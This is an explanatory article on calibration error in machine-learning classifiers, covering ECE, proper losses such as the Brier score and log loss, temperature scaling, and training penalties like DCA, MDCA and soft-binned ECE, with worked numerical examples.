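# Calibration error as a training loss: how the penalties work, how they are gamed, and what a proper loss adds

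## What is calibration error, and what is a proper loss?

Many machine-learning models output probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 95% chance that a photograph shows a dog. A model is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so that it rains after about seven in ten of the 70% forecasts. Calibration error measures the mismatch. Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way a century ago, and for most of the time since, calibration error has been a diagnostic that people compute for a forecaster or a trained model before trusting its probabilities.

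Since 2018 researchers have also added versions of calibration error to the training loss, the quantity that a learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce, and since 2025 they have used similar terms as rewards for language models. This use is more demanding because an optimiser will lower the number in any way available, including ways that leave the probabilities no more useful than before. Which ways are available depends on what calibration error measures and what it ignores. The natural comparison is with proper losses, an older family of measures that take more into account.

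### Confidence and calibration

A neural network that classifies images computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability is its confidence, meaning its estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

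Take a yes/no forecast first. Write $f(X)$ for the probability of "yes" that a model gives on input $X$, and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it outputs,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. It would take a long run of dry days after 70% forecasts of rain, not just one, to show that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

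With many classes, calibration has a strict form and a looser one. The strict form covers the whole list of probabilities. Among all cases where a model outputs 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for three classes, the classes must occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time. With a thousand classes, hardly any two cases share a list, so nobody can check this directly. The looser form, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and most later work adopted, applies only to the top label: among predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be correct. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. This puts no condition on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove that for squared distance and its relatives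 the top-label error is never larger than the error of the full list, so a model can have a low top-label error and a high full-list error.

### Expected calibration error

The quantity of interest is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. On real data each exact confidence value tends to occur only once, and a single case has an accuracy of either 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. That gives the expected calibration error, or ECE:

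$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ their accuracy and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence. For a yes/no forecast, the observed frequency of "yes" replaces accuracy and the mean forecast replaces mean confidence.

In *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) compute ECE for thirty cases from a three-class problem. They first treat it as a yes/no question, "is this class 1?", with five bins. The bins hold 11, 7, 3, 7 and 2 cases, and the gaps are 0.08, 0.08, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the cases gives an ECE of 0.187. More than half of that comes from the fourth bin, where the average forecast was 0.77 but class 1 occurred 29% of the time. The top-label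 ECE for the same thirty cases is 0.212, so an ECE value is ambiguous unless the reader knows which probabilities were used. ECE also depends on the number of bins, and in a finite sample even a calibrated model can show gaps by chance.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's observed frequency against its mean forecast, the two quantities that ECE compares. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues draw a diagram for 123 rain forecasts that the meteorologist Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of them, or 53%. That bin's point is above the diagonal because the forecasts were slightly too low. ECE discards the direction of the error when it takes absolute values, but the diagram doesn't show how many forecasts each point represents unless someone adds a histogram.

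ECE compares averages, so a forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every morning has an ECE of zero, even though the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that we should not use calibration metrics at all to judge how good a model's probabilities are, and should use proper losses instead.

### Proper losses

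A proper loss (statisticians say "proper scoring rule") needs no bins. It compares one stated probability with one outcome, and its defining property concerns what happens on average. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is $q$ and a model outputs $p$. Write $\ell(p, q)$ for the expected loss. The loss is proper if

$$\ell(q, q) \le \ell(p, q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only at $p = q$. In words, nothing beats the true probability, and under a strictly proper loss nothing else even ties with it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. McCarthy, better known as the designer of the Lisp programming language, stated the condition clearly in 1956.

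The two standard examples of proper losses, the Brier score and the log loss, are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, $(p - y)^2$. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Machine-learning papers also call it cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and it is the usual training loss for classifiers. If a model outputs 0.8 for rain and it rains, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.22. If it stays dry, they are 0.64 and 1.61.

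For the Brier score the proof of propriety takes two lines. The outcome is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Y)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p - q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on $p$. The rest is a square, which is zero at $p = q$ and positive everywhere else. For the log loss, the derivative of the expected value with respect to $p$ is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$.

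Some losses look sensible but are not proper, such as the absolute difference $|p - y|$. Its expected value is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$, a straight line in $p$, so the minimum is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. When the true probability $q$ is 0.9, predicting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.18, while predicting 1 gives only 0.10. Training on this loss would push a model to round its probabilities to 0 or 1.

Proper losses differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors. The Brier score of a single forecast never exceeds 1, while the log loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that then happens. Ferrer and Ramos describe a proper loss as the penalty incurred by someone who acts as well as possible on the stated probabilities, averaged over many possible trade-offs between false alarms and misses. They prefer the log loss for high-stakes uses because the Brier score gives less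 weight to trade-offs where the decision depends on a probability near 0 or 1. All proper losses give the true probabilities the best expected score, but, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two of them can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data.

The original Brier score sums the squared differences over all classes and ranges from 0 to 2. With two classes, it is twice $(p-y)^2$.

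### The split into calibration and refinement

Calibration error turns out to be one part of what a proper loss measures. Group together all cases that receive the same output, and let $C$ be the frequency of "yes" within a case's group. For the Brier score,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

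The calibration term is the squared gap between the model's output and how often the answer is "yes" when it gives that output. The refinement term is the uncertainty that remains within groups of cases that share an output. It is small when each group nearly always or nearly never ends in "yes", and large when every group is a mixture. The outputs affect this term only through which cases they group together. If a model outputs 0.99 wherever it used to output 0.9, and never used 0.99 before, the groups stay the same and so does the refinement term.

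*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) credits Sanders with finding this split for the Brier score in 1963 and Bröcker with extending it to proper losses in general in 2009. Each loss has its own distance and measure of spread. For the log loss, the spread is the entropy and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from using one set of probabilities when another is true.

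Part of the refinement term is noise that no model could remove, because the input may not determine the outcome. The rest is grouping loss, which a model incurs by giving the same output to cases whose true probabilities differ. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten cases and three classes in which both parts appear. The average Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration and 0.52 is refinement. A perfect model would still score 0.45. The remaining 0.07 of the refinement term is grouping loss, because the model gives identical probabilities to six cases that are of two kinds with different true probabilities.

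The vocabulary in this literature is inconsistent. "Reliability" is an older word for calibration. Many papers write refinement as uncertainty minus resolution, where uncertainty is the overall variance of the outcome and resolution is the variance of $C$ across groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses "sharpness" for the refinement term, where smaller is better, but Berta and colleagues use it for resolution, where larger is better.

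ECE is not the calibration term of the Brier score, because that term squares the gaps, and Ferrer and Ramos show that it is not the calibration term of any other proper loss either. They use the fact that, under any distance derived from a proper loss, the number with the smallest average distance to a set of frequencies is their mean. Absolute distance lacks this property. Three equal groups with frequencies 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.7, but the number with the smallest average absolute distance to them is their median, 0.9. Subtracting ECE from a Brier score or a log loss therefore does not give the refinement term.

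### A population with two groups

In an invented example, half of the cases, group A, have a true probability of 0.9 of ending in "yes", and the other half, group B, have a true probability of 0.3. Suppose there are enough cases that observed frequencies equal these probabilities, and that the two groups never share a bin.

The truthful predictor outputs 0.9 for group A and 0.3 for group B. Both gaps are zero, so its ECE is 0. Its expected Brier score in each group is the noise term $q(1-q)$:

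- group A: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- group B: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- average: (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15

No predictor can do better than 0.15 here.

The overconfident predictor outputs 0.99 for group A and 0.1 for group B. It separates the groups just as well but pushes both numbers towards the ends of the scale. On a reliability diagram its point for group A lies below the diagonal and its point for group B above it. The gaps are |0.9 − 0.99| = 0.09 and |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.20, so the ECE is (0.09 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.145. For the Brier score, add the squared gap to the noise in each group:

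- group A: 0.09 + 0.09² = 0.0981
- group B: 0.21 + 0.20² = 0.25
- average: (0.0981 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.174

| | Truthful predictor | Overconfident predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Output for group A (true probability 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Output for group B (true probability 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.145 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.174 |
| – calibration term | 0 | 0.024 |
| – refinement term | 0.150 | 0.150 |
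| Log loss | 0.468 | 0.617 |

The refinement terms are equal because both predictors keep the two groups apart. For the same reason there is no grouping loss, so all of the 0.15 is noise. The overconfidence raises the log loss by about a third and the Brier score by a sixth. In group A, most of the increase in log loss comes from the one case in ten that ends in "no" after an output of 0.99.

The top-label reading gives the same ECE. For group B, both predictors choose "no", which is right 70% of the time. The truthful predictor has confidence 0.7 in that answer, and the overconfident one has confidence 0.9.

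### Recalibration and temperature scaling

A miscalibrated model does not necessarily need retraining. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and uses data held out from training to fit a function that maps the model's outputs to better ones. Ferrer and Ramos explain that held-out data is needed because a modern network's probabilities are usually already well calibrated on its training cases and are a poor guide to its behaviour on new ones. Berta and colleagues show that the calibration term of a proper loss is exactly the amount of loss that the best possible such function would remove, and the refinement term is the amount that would remain.

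Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, is the simplest version in common use. It divides all of a model's logits by one number $T$, the temperature, chosen to minimise the log loss on the held-out data. A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from earlier give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the method cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Chidambaram and Ge applied it to a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier, and the ECE on the thousand-class ImageNet data fell from 9.4% to 2.6%. The log loss also improved, from 0.654 to 0.568, and the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.227 to 0.220.

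A single temperature cannot correct every distortion. In the two-group population, lowering the overconfident predictor's 0.99 to 0.9 takes a temperature of about 2.1, while raising its 0.1 to 0.3 takes about 2.6. Minimising the log loss gives a temperature of about 2.2, which produces outputs of 0.89 and 0.27. The ECE drops from 0.145 to about 0.02, and the Brier score returns to within 0.001 of 0.15.

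## Why train a model on the gap between confidence and accuracy?

Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities after training. Researchers add a calibration penalty to the loss to prevent miscalibration during training, where much of it arises. A network trained to minimise log loss can keep becoming more confident after its accuracy has stopped improving.

### How log loss leads to overconfidence

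Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a 5-layer design from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. When they tracked a 110-layer network during training, its log loss on test images rose in the later epochs (passes through the training data) while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident.

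In a two-class problem, let the margin $m$ be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class, so that the log loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Suppose every training case has a margin of 2, which gives the true class a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Doubling all the logits raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.018 without changing any prediction. Now suppose the same model gets a quarter of the cases wrong on new data, with margins of −2 on those cases and 2 on the rest. Doubling the logits then raises the average loss from 0.63 to 1.02. Accuracy stays at 75% while confidence rises from 88% to 98%, so the gap between them grows from 13 points to 23.

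*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) explains that if a model can classify its training data perfectly, no finite logits minimize its log loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) shows that as all the logits grow in proportion, the loss on a misclassified held-out case rises at a rate that depends on how far the true class's logit is below the highest one. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that growing margins widen the gap between confidence and accuracy only where the model is already overconfident and its accuracy is not improving. Where the model is underconfident, more confidence closes the gap.

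Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, give a more detailed account. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) with five different optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, and recorded ECE throughout. Alongside it they recorded sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. On the training data, the two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.84 under ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The authors trace both to the margins. With $K$ classes, the margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others. Write $Q$ for the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training set. Once every training case is correct, they prove,

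$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q.$$

With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every training example, training ECE cannot exceed 0.0004. This guarantee does not extend to test data, where each misclassified example has a negative margin and adds more than 1 to the average. Models trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, had unusually large training margins, and their training ECE fell almost to zero while their test ECE stayed high. All of these experiments used small image models, and it is an open question whether language models behave the same way.

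Stopping training earlier would limit the overconfidence, but refinement would fall short of its best. Berta and colleagues tracked both parts of the log loss on validation data for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, and found that calibration and refinement were best in different epochs. Neither was at its best in the epoch with the lowest total loss. They also analyse a linear classifier on two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The direction of its weight vector determines how well it separates the classes, and the vector's length determines how confident it is. For each direction, the classifier is calibrated at only one length, and training does not force the vector to have that length.

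### Why not just recalibrate?

Recalibration needs labelled cases that the model has not trained on, and it relies on future cases resembling them. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. If a hospital replaces its scanner, that assumption no longer holds, and a temperature fitted to the old images may be wrong for the new ones.

Temperature scaling also has only one parameter. Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, argue that calibrating during training uses millions of weights, so the correction can vary between images or even between pixels. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, add that temperature scaling cannot improve the features a network learns, because it acts only on the output.

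*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes ECE as the most popular calibration metric. A lower log loss does not guarantee a lower ECE, because ECE is not a term in the log loss, so anyone who will be judged on ECE also has a reason to put it in the loss. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) gives an example in which a small network, trained on log loss, chose a separate temperature for each ImageNet picture. The log loss fell through all 80 epochs, but ECE began to rise after epoch 30. By the end, the log loss was 15% lower than at epoch 30 and the ECE was 8% higher. *h-calibration* (2025) criticises older training-time remedies, such as penalising all confident outputs, for lacking a direct link to the metric. It also objects to training-time methods in general because they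 require retraining and tend to lower accuracy.

Berta and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts about training. Since recalibration removes calibration error with little computation and leaves refinement unchanged, they would use training to improve refinement. They fit a temperature after every epoch, keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after that correction, and recalibrate at the end. On three image datasets, this gave a lower test log loss than stopping on the ordinary validation loss and then applying temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers and likewise found that training losses designed for calibration brought no consistent benefit after recalibration. They did not test penalties based on the confidence–accuracy gap.

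### DCA: one gap for the whole batch

Networks train on mini-batches, small random subsets of the training data. Liang and colleagues add one term to the log loss of each batch and name it DCA, for the difference between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{loss} = \text{log loss} + \beta\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B) - \text{acc}(B)\,\bigr|$$

Here $B$ is a batch of $N$ predictions, $\text{conf}(B)$ is the average of their confidences $\hat{p}_i$, and $\text{acc}(B)$ is the share of correct predictions. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DCA is ECE with a single bin, so it avoids the difficulties of penalties that use several bins or a kernel.

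Training adjusts a model's weights by following derivatives. Average confidence changes smoothly with the weights, but accuracy depends on a count of correct predictions, so it stays constant until a prediction flips and then jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the penalty's gradient comes only from the confidences. If the model is overconfident, the penalty can lower its confidence but gives no direction for making it more accurate.

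### A batch of four predictions

Suppose a two-class model makes four predictions with confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.76, and the third is wrong. Mean confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.75, so the penalty is 0.15 before weighting. A small increase in any one confidence raises the mean by a quarter as much, so the derivative of the penalty is 1/4 for all four predictions.

The derivative of the average log loss is $-1/(4\hat{p}_i)$ for a correct prediction and $1/(4(1-\hat{p}_i))$ for a wrong one. In the table, a positive derivative means gradient descent lowers the confidence.

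| Confidence | Correct? | Derivative of log loss | Derivative of penalty | Sum with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | −0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.95 | yes | −0.26 | 0.25 | 2.24 |
| 0.90 | no | 2.50 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| 0.76 | yes | −0.33 | 0.25 | 2.17 |

Log loss raises the confidence of the three correct predictions and sharply lowers that of the wrong one, whereas the penalty lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues object to temperature scaling because it also lowers the confidence of correct predictions, but this penalty does the same whenever the batch is overconfident on average.

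The penalty acts on confidence through the logits, which makes its effect unhelpfully uneven. With two classes, a small change in a logit changes the confidence in proportion to $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, which is 0.0099 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.18 at 0.76. The penalty therefore acts about 18 times as strongly on the logits of the 0.76 prediction as on those of the 0.99 one, though the 0.76 prediction was correct and hardly overconfident.

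The table also shows why the weight $\beta$ matters. With a weight of 1, log loss still outweighs the penalty on every correct prediction, because $1/\hat{p}$ is larger than 1. With a weight of 10, the penalty outweighs log loss, and all four confidences fall until their mean equals the accuracy. Liang and colleagues found by experiment that weights of 1 or 5 were usually too small, and they mostly used 10 to 15.

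If the third prediction had been right, accuracy would be 1, the penalty would be 0.10, and every derivative would change sign, so the penalty would push all the confidences up. DCA can therefore restrain overconfidence only while accuracy on the training batches is below confidence. This is a serious limitation because a large network often gets its whole training set right. Morosini and colleagues' Muon runs had almost no calibration error on the training data but a good deal on the test data, so a penalty computed on training batches would have had almost nothing to correct.

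Morosini and colleagues added loss terms that keep the predictions and margins stable under small changes to the image, instead of penalizing the gap between confidence and accuracy directly. On CIFAR-10, this cut the test ECE of a 20-layer network trained with Muon from 6.5% to 1.9%, and accuracy rose slightly.

### What Liang and colleagues found

The original test of DCA covered four sets of medical images and four network designs, with two training runs for each of the 16 combinations. The authors froze the layers pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small classifier on top, with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This set-up probably made perfect training accuracy less likely and so left a larger gap between confidence and accuracy for the penalty to reduce. With the pretrained layers frozen, DCA could improve only the features in the added layers.

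On average, DCA reduced the ECE from 10.06% to 3.45%, while temperature scaling reached 4.27%. Mean accuracy was 83.1% without the penalty and 83.5% with it, and it rose in 11 of the 16 combinations. Averaging the published figures over the four networks gives a less even picture:

| Dataset | Log loss: ECE (%) | With temperature scaling | With DCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (head CT scans) | 1.86 | 4.00 | 1.04 |
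| DDSM (mammograms) | 19.95 | 4.40 | 7.37 |
| Mendeley V2 (chest X-rays) | 15.44 | 5.21 | 2.75 |
| Kather 5000 (tissue samples) | 3.00 | 3.47 | 2.63 |

On the mammograms, where overconfidence was worst, temperature scaling did better than DCA, and DCA also lowered accuracy by nearly two points. DCA's overall lead comes mostly from the head scans, where temperature scaling worsened the calibration of three of the four networks, raising one network's ECE from 1.0% to 8.1%. Without that dataset, the average ECE is 4.36% for temperature scaling and 4.25% for DCA.

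It is odd that a single fitted temperature did so much harm on a dataset with hundreds of thousands of images. The fitting may have gone wrong, since Berta and colleagues report that several implementations of temperature scaling optimise poorly. Liang and colleagues also trained with a class-weighted log loss, which by design moves probabilities away from the observed class frequencies, and a temperature cannot undo that shift.

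They also reported the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin. It barely changed on the three two-class datasets (0.281 without the penalty, 0.274 with it) and doubled on Kather 5000, from 0.27 to 0.54. This measure is noisy on a small test set, but DCA constrains only the average over a batch, so there was no strong reason to expect an improvement. They did not compare DCA with any other training-time method, saying that earlier work had found those no better than temperature scaling.

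### MDCA: one gap for each class

DCA looks only at the predicted class. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues extend the comparison to every class, and call the result MDCA, for multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy. For each class, it compares the average probability that the model gives to the class with the share of cases in the batch that belong to it:

$$\text{MDCA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{ij}\right|$$

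Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ for case $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if case $i$ belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise. As with DCA, a weight $\beta$ multiplies the penalty.

The label shares are constants, so the gradient again flows only through the probabilities. If a class has too much probability across the batch, the derivative is $1/(KN)$ for every case, and if it has too little, $-1/(KN)$. Both MDCA and DCA have gradients that treat the target as fixed, and the only extra irregularity in DCA is the jump when a prediction flips. The difference is therefore smaller than the MDCA paper suggests when it presents as a major advantage that MDCA is differentiable and DCA, which contains the accuracy, is not.

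A larger difference is that MDCA does not measure overconfidence directly. If all four predictions in the earlier batch were "yes", MDCA would also be 0.15 and would lower all four confidences. If instead the first two predictions were "yes" and the last two "no", with the same confidences and the same one wrong, the probabilities of "yes" would be 0.99, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.24. Their mean is 0.57, but three of the four cases are "yes", so MDCA would be 0.18 and would raise the probability of "yes" in all four cases. That would lower the confidence of the two "no" predictions but raise the confidence of the two "yes" predictions, which is already 0.99 and 0.95. DCA would still be 0.15 and would lower all four confidences. In both penalties, errors in opposite directions can cancel within a batch.

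Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tested MDCA on nine pairings of dataset and network, eight with images and one with text. They combined it with log loss and also with focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so that confident correct predictions count for less. They tried weights from 1 to 25 and reported the model with the best validation accuracy. They also re-ran DCA with log loss. The ECE values, in percent, were:

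| Dataset and network | Log loss | Log loss + DCA | Log loss + MDCA | Focal loss | Focal loss + MDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 4.25 | 4.00 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 3.27 | 3.38 | 3.15 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 12.45 | 11.31 | 9.94 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 9.32 | 9.29 | 8.95 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-20 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
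| SVHN, ResNet-56 | 1.82 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 3.89 | 0.23 |
| Mendeley V2, ResNet-50 | 4.78 | 8.29 | 3.63 | 8.17 | 4.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 14.91 | 17.40 | 14.22 | 2.26 | 1.99 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text), convolutional network | 14.78 | 15.30 | 16.53 | 13.35 | 16.55 |

Adding MDCA to log loss lowered the ECE in eight of the nine pairings, though only slightly in several. The main result in the abstract is an ECE of 0.72% on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.90% for the best earlier method. Most of the improvement over log loss came from focal loss, which alone cut the same network's ECE from 9.32% to 2.29%. Adding MDCA then cut it to 0.72%.

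They also compared MDCA with recalibration on three datasets, using a class-by-class version of ECE. Focal loss with MDCA beat log loss with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and was slightly worse on CIFAR-100. An experiment in which a network labelled every pixel of a photograph gave some support to the argument about pixels. The ECE was 7.8% with log loss, 6.1% after temperature scaling and 4.7% with focal loss and MDCA, which lowered pixel accuracy by 0.3 points.

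In these runs, DCA raised the ECE in five of the nine pairings. Both papers tested DCA on Mendeley V2 with a ResNet-50. It lowered the ECE from 14.8% to 2.9% in Liang and colleagues' experiment but raised it from 4.8% to 8.3% in Hebbalaguppe and colleagues'. The baselines differ so much that the two groups must have trained or evaluated the network quite differently. Choosing $\beta$ by accuracy may also have put DCA at a disadvantage, although the same rule applied to MDCA.

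Both penalties remain standard points of comparison. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP was fine-tuned by federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and share only the updated parameters. With PromptFL, a common federated method, the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 4.94% without a penalty, 4.98% with DCA and 5.07% with MDCA. In ordinary centralised training, DCA helped in some cases. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where it reduced the ECE of one fine-tuning method from 7.83% to 5.30%.

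## How is binned calibration error made differentiable?

DCA and MDCA average over a whole batch, so an overconfident prediction and an underconfident one can cancel. ECE limits the cancelling by sorting predictions into bins first, which makes ECE itself, with its ten or fifteen bins, the obvious next candidate for a penalty. Write $a_i$ for correctness, 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ predictions, weighting each bin's gap by its share of the cases gives

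$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m}(a_i - \hat{p}_i)\Bigr|.$$

Two quantities in this formula change in jumps, so neither has a useful derivative. A prediction stays in its bin until its confidence crosses a bin edge, then moves entirely to another bin. As in DCA, $a_i$ jumps only when the predicted class (the argmax) changes.

Within a bin, the derivative of ordinary ECE with respect to each confidence is $1/N$ if the bin is overconfident and $-1/N$ if it is underconfident, and DCA trains on these derivatives. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) therefore slightly overstates the problem in concluding that gradient methods cannot train on ordinary ECE. However, the gradient omits the effect of moving a prediction into another bin, which can be much larger than the effect within a bin.

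### What a hard bin edge does to the loss

Suppose a model with many classes makes three predictions with confidences of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.90. The first is wrong and the other two are right. There are two bins, with the edge at 0.5. In the lower bin the differences $a_i - \hat{p}_i$ are −0.40 and 0.51, which add up to 0.11. In the upper bin the only difference is 0.10. The ECE is (0.11 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.07.

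The lower bin is slightly underconfident on average, so gradient descent raises both confidences in it. When the 0.49 reaches 0.51, that prediction moves to the upper bin. The sums are now −0.40 and 0.59, so gradient descent has increased the ECE to 0.33, almost five times its starting value.

When a prediction crosses a bin boundary, the ECE changes by at most $2/N$, so each crossing matters less in a bigger batch. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, tried plain binned ECE as a penalty on CIFAR-100 and found that it worked when batches were large. The penalty reduced test ECE from 22.4% to 14.6% at a batch size of 512, 18.1% at 256 and 21.0% at 128, and hardly changed accuracy. They attribute the weaker effect in smaller batches to the bias of ECE in small samples rather than to the jumps at bin boundaries, and conclude that step functions do not in themselves prevent training.

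The direct approach worked less well for Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024, *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*), who predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. They used ECE only to fit a recalibration step, a linear map of the two output logits with six parameters, and not to train the networks themselves. Even so, they report that naive use of the ECE loss destabilised training, especially for an ensemble of models. They had to add further regularisation, after which the calibration curves lay close to the diagonal.

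The report of instability is a single sentence without measurements, so it doesn't establish the cause. The cause could be the jumps at bin edges or the absolute value. The derivative of the absolute value stays the same size however small the gap is and flips sign when the gap crosses zero, so a fixed step size can carry the parameters back and forth across the minimum. The paper's formula omits the absolute value, which must be a mistake, because without it the terms would cancel to zero with two classes and symmetric bins.

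### Soft bins

Karandikar and colleagues let each prediction belong partly to every bin. If $\xi_j$ is the centre of bin $j$, the share of a prediction with confidence $\hat{p}$ that goes to bin $j$ is a softmax of minus the squared distance to the centre:

$$u_j(\hat{p}) = \frac{\exp\bigl(-(\hat{p}-\xi_j)^2/T\bigr)}{\sum_{k}\exp\bigl(-(\hat{p}-\xi_k)^2/T\bigr)}$$

The number $T$ is again called a temperature, but it controls how blurred the bins are and has nothing to do with the model's logits. As $T$ goes to zero, the bins become hard again. Replacing membership by these shares gives the soft-binned ECE, or SB-ECE. For absolute gaps it is

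$$\text{SB-ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_j(\hat{p}_i)\,(a_i - \hat{p}_i)\Bigr|.$$

In the example, the two bins have centres 0.25 and 0.75, and the upper bin's share simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-(\hat{p}-0.5)/T})$. With $T = 0.1$, the three predictions put 0.27, 0.475 and 0.98 of themselves into the upper bin and the rest into the lower one. The weighted differences then sum to −0.023 in the lower bin and 0.233 in the upper, so SB-ECE is 0.256 / 3 = 0.085. Moving only the second prediction gives:

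| Confidence of the second prediction | ECE with hard bins | SB-ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.073 | 0.076 |
| 0.49 | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| 0.51 | 0.330 | 0.102 |
| 0.52 | 0.327 | 0.110 |

The hard version falls, jumps up at the bin edge, and falls again, while the soft version rises steadily. At 0.49 the hard version's derivative is −0.33 and the soft version's is about +0.86, so gradient descent would step in opposite directions under the two. The soft version's sign is the correct one, because crossing the edge increases the error.

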